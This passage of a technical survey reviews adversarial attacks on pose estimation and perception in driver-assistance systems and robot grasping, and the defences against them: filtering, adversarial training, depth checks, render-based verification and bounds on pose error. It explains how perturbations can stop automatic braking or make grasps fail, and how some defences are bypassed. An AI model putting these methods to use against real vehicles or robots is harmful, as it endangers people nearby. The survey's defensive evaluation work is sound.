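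At 10 frames per second, a shift in estimated position that grows by 0.5 m per frame looks like an extra speed of 5 m/s, and the predictor extrapolates this false motion. In simulated traffic, an attacker who knew the predictor's weights raised the average error of the two-second predicted path from about 0.7 m to 9.7 m. When the attacker had to compute the shifts on a different predictor, the average error was still about 5 m.

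A large prediction error doesn't always affect the vehicle. Zhang, Zhang and Mao also counted how often the predicted path came dangerously close to the victim. This happened in 19% to 50% of the simulated scenes, depending on the model and what the attacker knew, but in only 7% to 11% of scenes recorded with real vehicles.

They then ran simulations in the driving simulator CARLA in which the victim vehicle could react. Making a neighbouring car seem to drift into the victim's lane caused needless braking in 9 of 12 scenarios. Hiding a car that really was moving in raised the risk of a collision in 4 of 10 scenarios. These small samples show that pose errors can propagate through a complete driving system, but not that a camera attack can produce the required errors.

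### Other sensors and the brakes

A second sensor helps only if the detector gives it enough weight. Cui and colleagues tested their cone on two detectors that combine cameras with LiDAR. Changing only the cone's colours left the LiDAR data untouched. This attack succeeded in 100% of cases against DeepInteraction, which relied mostly on the camera, but in only 23% against BEVFusion. When they also changed the cone's shape, by up to 10 cm, success against BEVFusion rose to 81%.

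Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, traced how distance errors lead to a crash. They ran OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that works with more than 300 car models, in a simulator. They changed the network's estimate of the distance to the car ahead directly, rather than attacking images. Based on the effects of patches in earlier studies, they changed the estimate by 10 m when that car was within 80 m, 15 m within 25 m and 38 m within 20 m.

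The vehicle started at 50 mph behind slower traffic, in six scenarios with 20 runs each. With no safety measures, all 120 attacked runs ended in an accident. OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, ten of them when the car ahead stopped suddenly, so the attack did not cause every accident.

| Safety measure | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Automatic braking that uses the false distance | 19% |
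| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% |
| Automatic braking with its own sensor | 100% |

The braking rule explains the difference between the two automatic systems. Suppose the vehicle is still doing 50 mph, 19 m behind a car doing 30 mph. The true time to collision is 2.1 seconds, and at this speed the system brakes fully below 2.3 seconds. If the attack adds 38 m to the estimated distance, the time to collision appears to be 6.4 seconds. The system starts braking only below 5.9 seconds, so it does not brake.

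The 100% figure is probably a best case, because the simulated sensor always gave the correct distance, while a real radar or LiDAR can fail or raise false alarms. Even a quicker driver, with a reaction time of one second, prevented only 53% of the accidents.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation and say that the effect on actual vehicles remains uncertain. Wang, He and colleagues used a real camera but no vehicle control. Neither study shows how a production car would respond to a physical attack on its pose estimates.

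Separate detectors, trackers and planners are also becoming less common. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes models such as UniAD, in which perception, prediction and planning are trained together as one network. A white-box attacker can compute how each pixel affects such a model's planned path, instead of choosing a pose error and hoping that it reaches the planner. A braking system that doesn't depend on the network's plan would still help.

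## What a wrong pose does to a robot grasp

A car in the middle of its lane has 0.85 m of space on each side, but a gripper closing around an object may have only a centimetre. An error too small to matter on the road can therefore make a grasp fail.

### From a pose to a closed gripper

A robot that grasps a known object usually works like this:

1. The estimator computes the object's pose relative to the camera.
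2. The planner looks up a grasp stored with the object's 3D model, such as one finger on each side of a bottle, halfway up.
3. It converts this grasp from the object's coordinates into the robot's.
4. It computes the joint angles that bring the gripper there, which engineers call inverse kinematics.
5. The arm approaches the object, closes the fingers and lifts.

The third step multiplies three transformations, each made up of a rotation and a translation:

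$$
T_{\text{robot}\leftarrow\text{grasp}}=T_{\text{robot}\leftarrow\text{camera}}\;T_{\text{camera}\leftarrow\text{object}}\;T_{\text{object}\leftarrow\text{grasp}} .
$$

The gripper's target is calculated from three poses. The camera's pose relative to the robot comes from calibrating a fixed camera, and the gripper's pose relative to the object comes from the stored grasp. Only the object's pose relative to the camera depends on the image. Any error in that pose moves the gripper's target, and nothing later in the calculation corrects that error.

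In Yan and colleagues' humanoid robot, FoundationPose tracks a drink bottle, and a planner built in the Unity game engine turns the pose into joint commands. The system isn't monocular, because its camera also measures depth. The estimated position of a stationary bottle had a standard deviation of about 1 mm, which rose to 6.4 mm when something partly hid the bottle. These figures measure only scatter, so they would not reveal a constant offset, which an attack might cause.

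### How much error a grasp tolerates

Suppose a robot with a two-finger gripper has to pick up the same bottle, 60 mm wide and 220 mm high, using only a colour image. The gripper opens to 80 mm, leaving 10 mm on each side. If the estimated position is more than 10 mm off to the side, one finger comes down on the bottle. If the error is smaller, one finger touches first and pushes the bottle towards the middle, which is usually harmless but can tip a tall object.

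With the bottle 70 cm away and the camera from the earlier examples, a sideways error of 10 mm corresponds to about 8 pixels. Depth is again more sensitive to pixel errors. If the fingers close along the camera's line of sight, an error of 2.6 pixels in the bottle's apparent height takes up the full 10 mm tolerance.

If the fingers instead close from the left and right of the camera's view, a depth error makes them grip the bottle in front of or behind its widest part. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, narrow fingertips can press on a surface at up to 31 degrees from perpendicular before they slip. For this bottle, that allows a depth error of about 15 mm, or 4 pixels in apparent height. Grasping from this direction therefore gives the robot a little more tolerance, but depth is still the easiest thing to attack.

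Rotation errors matter most when the grasp is far from the centre of rotation. A rotation error θ moves a point at distance r by

$$
2r\sin(\theta/2),
$$

so an error of 10 degrees moves the far end of a 200 mm handle by about 35 mm. A gripper that aims for the end of the handle will probably miss it.

### Why a pose can pass the benchmark and fail the grasp

Let g be the point on the object that the gripper aims for. A wrong pose displaces it by

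$$
e_g=\lVert(\hat{R}g+\hat{t})-(Rg+t)\rVert .
$$

ADD averages this expression over every point on the model. But whether the grasp succeeds depends only on the error at the few points the fingers touch, and on whether that error is in a direction where the gripper has room.

The benchmark defines an object's diameter as the greatest distance between two of its points. The bottle's diameter is 228 mm, so its ADD limit is almost 23 mm. A sideways error of 15 mm passes the test but brings a finger down on the bottle. For such a symmetric object, researchers would probably use ADD-S, which is even more lenient.

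The handle gives a similar result. If it turns 10 degrees about one end, the far end moves 35 mm, but the model's points move only 17 mm on average. The limit for a 200 mm object is 20 mm, so the pose passes. The average is even lower if the handle belongs to a hammer and most of the model's points are in the head, near the centre of rotation.

*Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability* (2026) makes the same criticism of the benchmark. It notes that a grasp near an edge can fail because the contact is a few millimetres off, and that a single pose without any uncertainty gives the planner no warning of this. The paper proposes building a distribution of likely poses from the estimator's past errors and planning the grasp with it. This could help with ordinary mistakes, but past errors on clean images are a poor guide to the errors an attacker would choose.

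Some large pose errors are harmless. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the estimated rotation of the stationary bottle varied by 34 degrees, but mostly about the bottle's own axis, which does not change where the gripper's fingers need to close.

### Whether anyone has measured grasps under attack

As of October 2026, no published study appears to measure grasp success under an attack on an object pose estimator, although the large robotics literature may contain one. Zhang and colleagues name robotic grasping as an application but report pose scores rather than grasp success, and so do Guo and colleagues for their backdoor.

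These scores are hard to convert into failed grasps. Under U6DA, PVNet's ADD accuracy on the bench vise was 19.65%. A pose can pass ADD and still be almost 25 mm off, so a gripper with a 10 mm margin might succeed less than 19.65% of the time. But it could also succeed with some poses that fail ADD, if the error lies along a part that the gripper can hold anywhere. Robots with depth cameras would probably fail less often, because U6DA had much less effect on the RGB-D models.

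*Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping* (2026) compared the effects of pose errors and 3D model errors in simulations without an attack. It concludes that pose accuracy is the main factor in whether a grasp succeeds. An imperfect 3D model left the robot with far fewer grasps to choose from, but as long as enough remained, success with FoundationPose hardly dropped.

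*Is Image-based Object Pose Estimation Ready to Support Grasping?* (2025) defines reference grasps for each combination of object and gripper, runs five pose estimators on single colour images from BOP datasets, and simulates the grasps that follow from the predicted poses. Some combinations of estimator, gripper and object were more sensitive to error than others. To estimate how attacks affect grasping, researchers could run the same simulation on attacked images and, as a control, with random noise of the same size. This would at least give a simulated success rate, without the cost of a robot.

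### Attacks on the mechanics of grasping

A grasp can also fail when the pose estimate is correct. *AdvGrasp* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) changes the object's shape so that a given grasp holds it less well.

The fingers hold an object up by friction. A finger that presses with force N can support at most μN, where μ is the friction coefficient, so two fingers can lift an object of mass m only if

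$$
2\mu N\ge mg .
$$

For a 1 kg object and μ = 0.6, the value used in the simulations, each finger must press with at least 8.2 newtons. This assumes that the fingers press on vertical surfaces and that the object's centre of mass lies on the line between them. If the centre of mass lies to one side, the object tends to rotate, and the fingers must press harder to stop it.

AdvGrasp starts with an object and a grasp that works. It deforms the object in small steps to increase this turning effect or tilt the surface under the fingertips, while a penalty keeps the surface smooth. Wang, Han and colleagues tested it on 20 objects in simulation, counting a grasp as failed if the object slipped by more than 20 mm or turned by more than 10 degrees. The table gives averages over the 20 objects, calculated from their results.

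| Measure | Two fingers | Three fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Least grip force that lifts 1 kg | 19.8 → 26.1 N | 11.8 → 19.9 N |
| Greatest mass lifted with 50 N per finger | 3.6 → 3.1 kg | 5.8 → 3.1 kg |
| Strongest push withstood while holding 1 kg | 32.8 → 21.6 N | 43.0 → 27.4 N |

The results varied a lot between objects. In a two-finger grasp, the computer mouse could withstand a push of 25 N before the attack and only 1 N after it, but six of the 20 objects became easier to lift. A version of the attack that targeted only lifting was more reliable, making 18 of the 20 harder to lift.

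For a physical test, they 3D-printed two of the objects and filled them with lead balls until each weighed 1 kg. A real gripper lifted the original cosmetics bottle with a force of 30 N and the original soup can with 20 N, but dropped the deformed versions at the same forces. These results support the simulation, in which the minimum force was 27.9 N for the original bottle and 32.8 N for the deformed one, and 16.2 N for the original can and 32.0 N for the deformed one. By those figures, a slightly firmer grip would have held the deformed bottle, but the deformed can would have needed 60% more force than the 20 N used.

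A better pose estimator would not help against AdvGrasp, because the gripper already goes to the right place. A firmer grip does not help when the estimated pose is wrong, and it may do more damage.

Other attacks target the network that scores possible grasps. According to Wang, Han and colleagues, Alharthi and Brandão (2024) lowered these scores by changing a single pixel or placing a barely visible sphere in the scene. But a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse grasp. In one example from *AdvGrasp*, a grasp with a high score failed and one with a low score succeeded.

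### Robots that act without estimating a pose

Some robots are controlled by a neural network called a policy, which takes camera images, often with a written instruction, and outputs movements directly, without a separate pose estimator. Three attacks from 2026 disrupt such policies by changing the appearance of something in the scene.

*Tex3D* changes the surface colours of the object the robot has to handle. In one set of simulated tasks, the policy OpenVLA failed 15.6% of the time with normal objects and 96.7% with the most effective textures. Across all four sets of tasks, its average failure rate rose from 24.1% to 90.5%. The failure rate of π0.5, the most robust of the four policies tested, rose from 2.8% to 71.2%. On a real arm with one colour camera and 3D-printed objects, the failure rate was about 67%.

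Painting the object plain green, red, yellow or blue had little effect, raising OpenVLA's failure rate on the first set of tasks to at most 24.4%. Random noise raised it to 24.6%. The optimised pattern therefore caused most of the failures.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, added a decoy without altering the target. Their simulated robot, which had a camera on its wrist, was supposed to reach a soup can but usually went to a specially textured mustard bottle instead. The camera's view changes as the arm moves, so the texture has to keep attracting the robot. When they optimised the texture only to disrupt the robot's movements, the decoy soon left the camera's view and the robot recovered, failing just 15% of the time.

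Across combinations of decoy and setting, each tested in 30 real trials, the robot failed to reach its target in 60% to 77% of trials and went to the decoy in 50% to 73%. The task involved no grasping, and coming within 10 cm of the object counted as reaching it.

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) placed a 25 cm square pattern under the target object. The pattern was computed on one policy and tested in simulation on that policy and four others. Average task success fell from 93–99% to 24–50%. A random pattern in the same place reduced success to 62–92%, so part of the drop came from the square's presence rather than the computed pattern.

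The patch's position also determined which part of a task failed. In two-object tasks, the robot completed only 2% to 3% when the patch was moved under the second object. In almost nine out of ten failures, it had already handled the first object correctly. Printed patches also reportedly disrupted a real robot.

These results show that an attacker can make a robot mishandle an object without changing the object's shape or function, and sometimes without touching the object.

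These attacks on robot policies are not evidence about pose estimators, however, because the policies have no 3D model of the object and no PnP solver. The attackers optimised their patterns against a policy's movements or the internal features that produce them. When a task fails, it isn't clear whether the policy got the object's position wrong, misidentified the object or failed to keep track of the task's steps. A policy also takes a new image after each movement, so it can correct errors but can also accumulate them. A pose-based robot may carry out the whole grasp from one image.

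An attacker could adapt Tex3D's method to a pose estimator by optimising the texture to displace the keypoints. The resulting pattern would cover exactly the pixels that PVNet uses for voting.

### Damage, and the checks that would prevent it

The most likely result of a wrong pose is a failed grasp, in which the fingers close on nothing or the object slips and falls. A finger that comes down on the object can crack it or bend the gripper. Yan and colleagues control the arm by position, so a motor pushes harder the further its joint lags behind the commanded angle. If an obstacle blocks the hand, the force grows as the planned movement continues.

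The risk to people depends on how far off the pose is and how fast the arm moves. Yan and colleagues limit each joint to 2 radians per second. At that speed, a single joint moves a hand that is half a metre from it at 1 m/s. The size of the pose errors under U6DA is unknown, so a robot might miss by 2 cm or by 20 cm. A person working beside it might be safe from the smaller miss but get hit by the larger one.

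Grasping systems can endanger people even without an attack, because networks that propose grasps directly from an image may treat a person's hand as an object to pick up. *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) both use adversarial patterns to change the network's scores so that the robot avoids the hand. Mistaking a hand for an object is a different error from a wrong pose, but it could cause the same injury.

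The checks in Yan and colleagues' system would catch only crude pose errors. The tracker reports the object as lost if its position jumps by more than 15 cm or its rotation by more than 90 degrees between two frames. An attack that adds 5 mm per frame would not trigger this check, yet it exceeds the 10 mm margin of the two-finger example within three frames, a tenth of a second at 30 frames per second. If the attack is already running when tracking starts, there may be no jump. Limits on joint angle and speed restrict the arm's motion but do not detect that it is going to the wrong place.

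A workspace limit stops the arm from entering areas where people stand or aiming below the tabletop. It works against large errors and depth errors that would place a bottle inside the table, but it can't detect a 15 mm sideways error in the middle of the table.

Force sensing catches many of the remaining errors, but only after contact. The gripper should meet no resistance on the way down, so the robot can stop as soon as it detects any. This would limit the damage if a finger lands on a rigid part. Force sensing is less useful for the bottle, which may fall before the force is large enough to stop the arm. If the bottle weighs 500 g and its base does not slide, a sideways push of about 1 N at a height of 150 mm is enough to tip it over.

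The robot can also check how far apart the fingers stopped, which should be 60 mm on this bottle. If they closed completely, they missed it. If they stopped at 52 mm, narrow fingertips are gripping the bottle about 15 mm away from its widest part and are close to slipping. After lifting, a force sensor in the wrist can confirm that the gripper is carrying the object's weight and continues to carry it. This check would also reveal an object that AdvGrasp has made harder to hold.

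Force and finger-position sensors do not depend on the camera image, so an attacker who can change only the image can't hide a pose error from them. An attacker who controls the robot's computer might also falsify the sensor readings. A separate safety controller that reads the sensors directly would be harder to bypass.

Any of these checks may miss an error that leaves the grip secure. If the fingers hold a long metal part 8 mm from the intended point along its length, the measured width will be right and the measured weight nearly right. The robot will then carry the part safely and put it down 8 mm from where it belongs.

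## Defences: filtering, training, depth and checking the pose

Force and finger-position sensors detect a wrong pose only after the gripper has touched something, which would be too late for a car. Engineers can also defend the system earlier by cleaning the image, training the network on attacked images, measuring depth, or checking the pose before anything moves. Few experiments on pose models have included an attacker who knows about the defence, so many of the published results are closer to best-case estimates of how well these defences work.

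### Filtering the image

A perturbation is made of small, precise changes, so a filter that removes fine detail might remove much of it. Zhang and colleagues tested two filters on U6DA images of the bench vise. PVNet's ADD accuracy on the attacked images was 19.65% without a filter, 20.25% with pixel deflection and 1.74% with JPEG compression.

Pixel deflection, from *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, then smooths the image with wavelet denoising. Pixels it doesn't replace keep their perturbation until the smoothing step. The gain is very small, at 0.6 points, or about six images in a thousand.

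JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, writes each block as a weighted sum of cosine patterns, and rounds the weights, usually most coarsely for the finest patterns. The drop to 1.74% is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues do not report PVNet's accuracy on clean images after compression. If that accuracy stayed near 99%, compression made the attack stronger, but if it fell to a few per cent, compression alone spoiled the keypoints and the attack hardly mattered. They also do not give the compression settings, which matter because a light setting barely changes an image while a heavy one blurs the edges that keypoints depend on.

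They conclude that denoising defences are ineffective against U6DA, but they tested only one object and one model, which is not enough to show that filtering fails in general. A better test would filter clean, attacked and randomly noisy images at several strengths, for several objects and models.

The stronger argument against relying on filters comes from image classification. Pixel deflection has no useful gradient, which was meant to stop white-box attacks. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) reports an attack that gets around this with a method called BPDA. The attacker runs the real filter f on the image but replaces its gradient with that of a simpler function. Since a filter's output resembles its input, the simplest choice is to treat the filter as if it changed nothing:

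$$
\nabla_x L(f(x))\approx\nabla_z L(z)\big|_{z=f(x)} .
$$

The attack cut the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%. Targeted attacks succeeded 97% of the time, even though success required the chosen wrong label in nine out of ten runs of the randomised filter. Theau and Ducoffe used the same technique when they replaced a PnP solver with BPnP. An attacker could handle JPEG's rounding the same way, and a transfer attacker could put the filter in front of the surrogate while computing the perturbation.

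### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the network's weights instead of the image. For N training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, it looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$
\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).
$$

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an iterated gradient attack. They then update the weights on the attacked images and repeat. With three attack steps per image, training takes roughly four times the usual computation.

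In *AdvMono3D*, Li and colleagues used this approach to build DART3D, a monocular 3D box detector for cars. They attacked the training images with their own method, using three steps and ε = 3, and added a denoiser. If an attack raises a pixel value from 100 to 103, the denoiser learns to output 97, not 100. By the linear approximation, subtracting the perturbation from the original image lowers the detector's loss about as much as adding it raises the loss, so the denoiser learns to produce an image that is easier for the detector than the original.

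During training, a random draw decides whether the image passes through the denoiser or goes straight to the detector. This random switch is what Li and colleagues mean by "uncertainty". Uncertainty about depth enters separately, through the loss

$$
\ell_{\text{depth}}=\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\lvert D-d\rvert+\log\sigma ,
$$

where D is the predicted depth, d the true depth and σ the network's own estimate of its uncertainty. A large σ softens the penalty for a wrong depth, but log σ makes it costly to be uncertain everywhere. The loss is lowest when σ is √2 times the actual error. Li and colleagues took this loss from earlier work, so it is not what distinguishes DART3D from plain adversarial training.

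The abstract of *AdvMono3D* reports average precision gains of 4.415, 4.112 and 3.195 points over plain adversarial training for easy, moderate and hard cars on KITTI. The detailed results give 4.451 and 4.122 for the first two, so the abstract probably contains typos. On clean images, DART3D scored 19.700, 14.910 and 12.016. The table compares its results for moderate cars with those of GUPNet, whose design DART3D largely follows.

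| Detector | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GUPNet, ordinary training | 16.4 | 1.0 |
| GUPNet, adversarial training | 13.6 | 4.9 |
| DART3D without denoiser or random switch | not given | 3.9 |
| DART3D | 14.9 | 8.0 |

DART3D doubled the precision of plain adversarial training but still lost almost half of its clean precision under attack. Almost all of the gain came from combining its two parts, a denoiser and a random switch. For cars of moderate difficulty, the denoiser alone added 0.12 points and the switch alone added 0.06. The size of the combined gain needs confirmation because there is only one result per setting and it isn't clear what the switch turned on and off without a denoiser.

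Li and colleagues' detector did best when it used the denoiser and the attacker did not know about it. They consider that situation hard to arrange and mainly assume that the attacker knows about the denoiser. Such an attacker could average the gradients with and without the denoiser, so that one perturbation works in both cases, but they report no such attack. An attacker could also use a larger perturbation budget than the one used in training, or change an object in the scene instead of the pixels.

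*SABER* (2025) replaced 10% of the training images for BEVDet, a road detector, with attacked ones (ε = 8, 20 steps) and fine-tuned the model for two epochs. It then tested the fine-tuned model with an adversarial object optimised on the standard BEVDet. This measures only whether an old attack transfers to the new model. An attacker with the new model's weights could optimise a new object against it.

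As of October 2026, no published study appears to train a 6D object pose model on pixel attacks. *DeceptionNet* (2019) comes closest. It uses a second network to alter the training images and make the pose network's task harder, within set limits on changes to background, noise, shape and lighting. This was meant to help a model trained on synthetic images work on real ones, not to resist attacks. On cropped LINEMOD images, the average rotation error fell from 73.7 to 50.4 degrees when the second network changed only the background. When it could also add noise, the error rose to 52.8 degrees, so this result gives no reason to expect protection against pixel perturbations.

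Adversarial training may be harder for pose estimation than for classification. The 102 mm object from the earlier examples fails the ADD test if its apparent size is wrong by 0.6 pixels at one metre, so a robust network has to suppress very small shifts without losing precision on clean images. GUPNet lost 2.8 points of clean precision on moderate-difficulty cars. Training on attacked images also doesn't remove a backdoor if the images don't contain its trigger. Similarly, Guo and colleagues could not restore correct poses by retraining on clean images.

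### Measuring depth

A depth sensor gives the distance Z at each pixel, so the system can compute the 3D position of the observed surface point directly:

$$
P=Z\,K^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}u\\ v\\ 1\end{bmatrix}.
$$

As with FreeZeV2, an attacker who changes only colours can affect how the system matches these points to the model but cannot move the points. The measured points therefore reveal the scale error that RANSAC cannot detect in a colour image. A pose 3% too far away can fit the network's correspondences perfectly, but at one metre it places the model's surface about 30 mm behind the measured points.

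However, measured geometry constrains some poses poorly. A thin book can slide along a table with little change in depth except at its edges, and a bottle can turn about its axis with no change in depth. These limits are consistent with the results under the U6DA attack, where average ADD accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 10.3 points for three RGB-D models but by far more for some objects.

How well depth data protects a system depends on how the network combines it with the camera image. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) attacked camera-LiDAR detectors through the camera alone. A patch visible only to the camera could hide a vehicle from the combined detector, even though researchers had considered the camera the less important sensor because LiDAR alone gives better 3D detection. A safer design would check the camera-based pose against the measured points in a separate step, so that errors in that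 pose cannot override the measurements.

An attacker who can affect both sensors removes this protection. On a robot's computer, the attacker could multiply the object's depth values by 1.03 to match an estimated pose that is 3% too far away, but would also have to adjust the depths around the object so that it doesn't appear to float above the table or sink into it. In the physical scene, the attacker can change an object's shape as well as its colours. Cui and colleagues also cite work by Lou (2026) on attacks that misalign the sensors' data in time. If a car approaches at 10 m/s, a delay of 0.1 seconds in one sensor's data makes the two measurements of the car's distance differ by a metre.

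### Rendering the object at its estimated pose

A system with an exact 3D model of the object can test a pose by rendering the object in that pose and comparing the result with the camera image. A displaced outline or the wrong side of a label indicates an error. *VeREFINE* (2019) distinguishes verification, which accepts or rejects a pose, from refinement, which adjusts the pose to reduce the mismatch.

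*Self-supervised 6D Object Pose Estimation for Robot Manipulation* (2019) describes a verification step that uses both colour and depth. A neural network condenses the rendered and real images of the object into two lists of numbers, ĉ and c, and the system computes their similarity:

$$
s=\frac{\hat{c}\cdot c}{\lVert\hat{c}\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}.
$$

It also computes the difference between the rendered and measured depths. If s is too low or the depth difference is too high, the system declares a failure and re-estimates the pose from scratch.

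With only a colour image, the check is worst at detecting errors in distance, where the ADD test is strictest. If an attack shifts the estimated position of the 102 mm object sideways by 12 pixels, the rendered outline clearly misses the real one. But if the estimate places the object 3% too far away, each edge of the outline is off by less than a pixel, even though the position error is almost three times the ADD limit.

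Refinement has the opposite weakness, because it needs a starting pose close to the right one. *MegaPose* (2022), which handles new objects by rendering and comparing, most often fails when its first estimate is too inaccurate for its refiner to correct. To find that estimate, it renders and scores 520 candidate poses, which takes about 2.5 seconds. The refiner alone runs at 20 Hz, so a robot could use it to check every frame and repeat the full search only after a failure.

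An attacker who knows about the check can try to fool it too. If a neural network does the comparison, one perturbation could target both the pose and the similarity score. A simple comparison of edges would be harder to fool. If an object and its background differ by c grey levels, a perturbation that changes each pixel by at most ε levels leaves a difference of at least c − 2ε. At ε = 16, any edge with a contrast above 32 levels therefore remains. Such a check may still not be accurate enough in clutter. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) lists occlusion, missing texture, symmetry, transparent or reflective materials and clutter as conditions that weaken verification, and notes that a good comparison can be too slow for inspection on a production line.

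### GRIP in dark and cluttered scenes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *GRIP*, made rendering part of the search for the pose. A neural network proposes boxes around the object in the colour image, each with a confidence score. The system keeps even unlikely boxes, in case one of them is right. It then works through these steps:

1. Draw 625 candidate poses, most of them in the boxes with high confidence.
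2. Render each candidate and count how many of its surface points lie within 5 mm of the measured ones.
3. Combine this count with separate counts for sharp edges and flat areas and with the evidence from the boxes. Geometry makes up 80% of the score.
4. Redraw the candidates in proportion to their scores, move each one slightly at random, and repeat.

The search usually settles after about 150 rounds, which take just under ten seconds.

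The "adversarial" conditions in this study were difficult scenes, not pixel-level perturbations. Chen and colleagues photographed 40 arrangements of household objects, each once in normal light, once in the dark, twice with a single light source and three times in clutter. They compared GRIP with PoseCNN on 15 objects, adding a final step to PoseCNN that aligns the object model with the measured depth. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy as the permitted error increases from 0 to 4 cm, scaled so that 1 is perfect.

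| Condition | PoseCNN with depth alignment | GRIP | GRIP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.177 |
| Dark or single light | 0.414 | 0.529 | 0.115 |
| Clutter | 0.356 | 0.499 | 0.144 |

GRIP was more accurate than PoseCNN in all three conditions, but its lead was largest in normal scenes. Poor lighting lowered GRIP's score by 13% and PoseCNN's by only 4%, while clutter lowered both by about the same amount. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that GRIP is accurate than that it is robust. GRIP did badly on thin objects, which give few depth points. In poor lighting, it scored 0.165 on the scissors, while PoseCNN scored 0.581.

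A colour perturbation could affect GRIP only through the boxes, which determine where the search starts and a fifth of the score. That might be enough to make GRIP confuse two objects with the same shape. In one cluttered scene, it settled on the extra-large clamp instead of the large one. An attacker might get a robot to pick up the wrong one of two cans that differ only in their labels, because depth measurements don't show the labels.

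### Checks that use only the keypoints

Rendering takes time, so *Detecting Pose Estimation Failures via Keypoint Self-Consistency* (Chan, 2026) tests whether the keypoints alone can reveal a bad pose. A simple classifier receives the distance between each pair of keypoints, multiplied by the estimated depth, along with the reprojection errors and the network's confidence in each keypoint. Chan trained it on a fifth of the LINEMOD Occlusion images and tested it on the rest.

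The classifier gave a wrong pose a higher failure score than a correct one in 83% of comparisons when "wrong" meant a rotation error above 5 degrees, and in 90.5% when it meant an error above 10 degrees. Using only the network's confidence ranked the two poses correctly in about 66% and 80% of comparisons. The check added 44 milliseconds to a 330-millisecond pipeline. Adding features from a rendered image made almost no difference to accuracy and more than tripled the total time.

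These were ordinary failures, and an attacker can choose errors that the check would miss. If all the keypoints move as they would under a change of pose, the reprojection errors stay near zero. The scaled distances do not reveal a depth error either, because when the keypoints move 3% closer together, the estimated depth rises by 3% and the product of spacing and depth stays the same. Chan measured only rotation errors, arguing that translation depends mainly on the detector.

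Even a check that uses rendering can miss such an attack, depending on what it compares. One of Chan's features runs the keypoint network on an image rendered at the estimated pose and compares the resulting keypoints with the original ones. If an attack shifts the pose to the left, the rendered object is also too far left, and the two sets of keypoints match. Comparing the rendered outline with the object's outline in the photograph can expose the shift, because the photograph still shows the object in the right place. However, Chan obtained the outline in the photograph from another neural network, which an attacker could also target.

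### Comparing cameras and frames

Two cameras should place the same object at the same point in the robot's coordinates:

$$
T_{\text{robot}\leftarrow A}\,T_{A\leftarrow\text{object}}=T_{\text{robot}\leftarrow B}\,T_{B\leftarrow\text{object}} .
$$

Comparing pose estimates from two cameras is most useful when the cameras look from different directions. At one metre, a one-pixel error in the 102 mm object's apparent size moves the estimate about 17 mm along camera A's line of sight. If camera B is also a metre away but at right angles to A, the same 17 mm is a sideways error of about 10 pixels in B's image. An attacker would have to alter both videos so that the false poses agree.

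Comparing successive frames from one camera provides a similar test, because the estimated pose of a stationary object should not jump. This test might detect U6DA, since Zhang and colleagues chose the direction of the shift at random for each image. If the estimated pose follows the shift, it would jump back and forth between frames. An attacker who knows about the test can keep the direction constant and increase the shift slowly.

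Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, trained a detector to find inconsistencies between images from three overlapping cameras on a simulated car and between frames 0.05 seconds apart. The detector does not check object poses. They tested it on blur like that which sound waves can cause in a stabilised camera, coloured stripes like those electromagnetic interference causes, and a digital perturbation that adds false objects. The blur cut one driving system's score from 100 to 0.13 when it affected every frame and to 36 when it affected about two frames a second.

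The detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but like the spacecraft detector of Wang and colleagues, it had trained on the same kinds of attack it was tested on. An existing detector that doesn't rely on such consistency reached 98.1%, so these attacks probably leave visible traces in single images. Although there were no false alarms in the 1,780 clean samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, or one false alarm every 30 seconds at 20 frames per second. Sahu and colleagues say they assume attackers don't know about the detector.

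A robot with a camera on its arm can also move to get a better view. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) trains a system to choose its viewpoints. It reports 95% fewer successful patch attacks, and also protection against attacks designed with the defence in mind. It tests the system on object classification, face recognition and object detection, but not on pose estimation. Moving the camera makes sense against a printed pattern that works best from certain angles, but helps less against an attacker who can alter every new frame.

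When a check fails, the system needs a safe response. Sahu and colleagues suggest handing control to a backup that parks the car, but leave this to future work. An attacker could then make the check fail on purpose to trigger the response. Stopping a robot arm usually only delays its work, but stopping a car on a motorway can cause an accident.

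## Guaranteed bounds on the pose error

Testing a defence shows how it copes with the attacks tried, but it can't rule out other attacks because there are too many possible images to test. Even if an attacker can change each colour value in a 640×480 image by at most one intensity level, the number of possible images has about 440,000 digits. A guarantee therefore needs a mathematical proof that covers all of them.

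Researchers have worked on two kinds of guarantee for systems that detect keypoints and then solve PnP. One is a proof that the pose stays within a tolerance for every image in a stated set. The other is a statistical bound on the pose error that holds with a chosen probability if the keypoint errors meet certain assumptions.

### Failing to find an attack and proving there is none

To prove something about a whole set of images, a verifier passes the set through the network layer by layer and computes a region that contains every possible output. If everything in that region is acceptable, so is the output for every image in the set. The region is usually larger than the exact set of outputs, which would take too long to compute.

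A verifier is sound if it never certifies a network that could fail, and complete if it certifies every network that cannot fail. The oversized region keeps a verifier sound but makes it incomplete, so a failure to certify doesn't show that an attack exists. A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is robust. Theau and Ducoffe's runway search, though thorough, has the same limitation as an attack.

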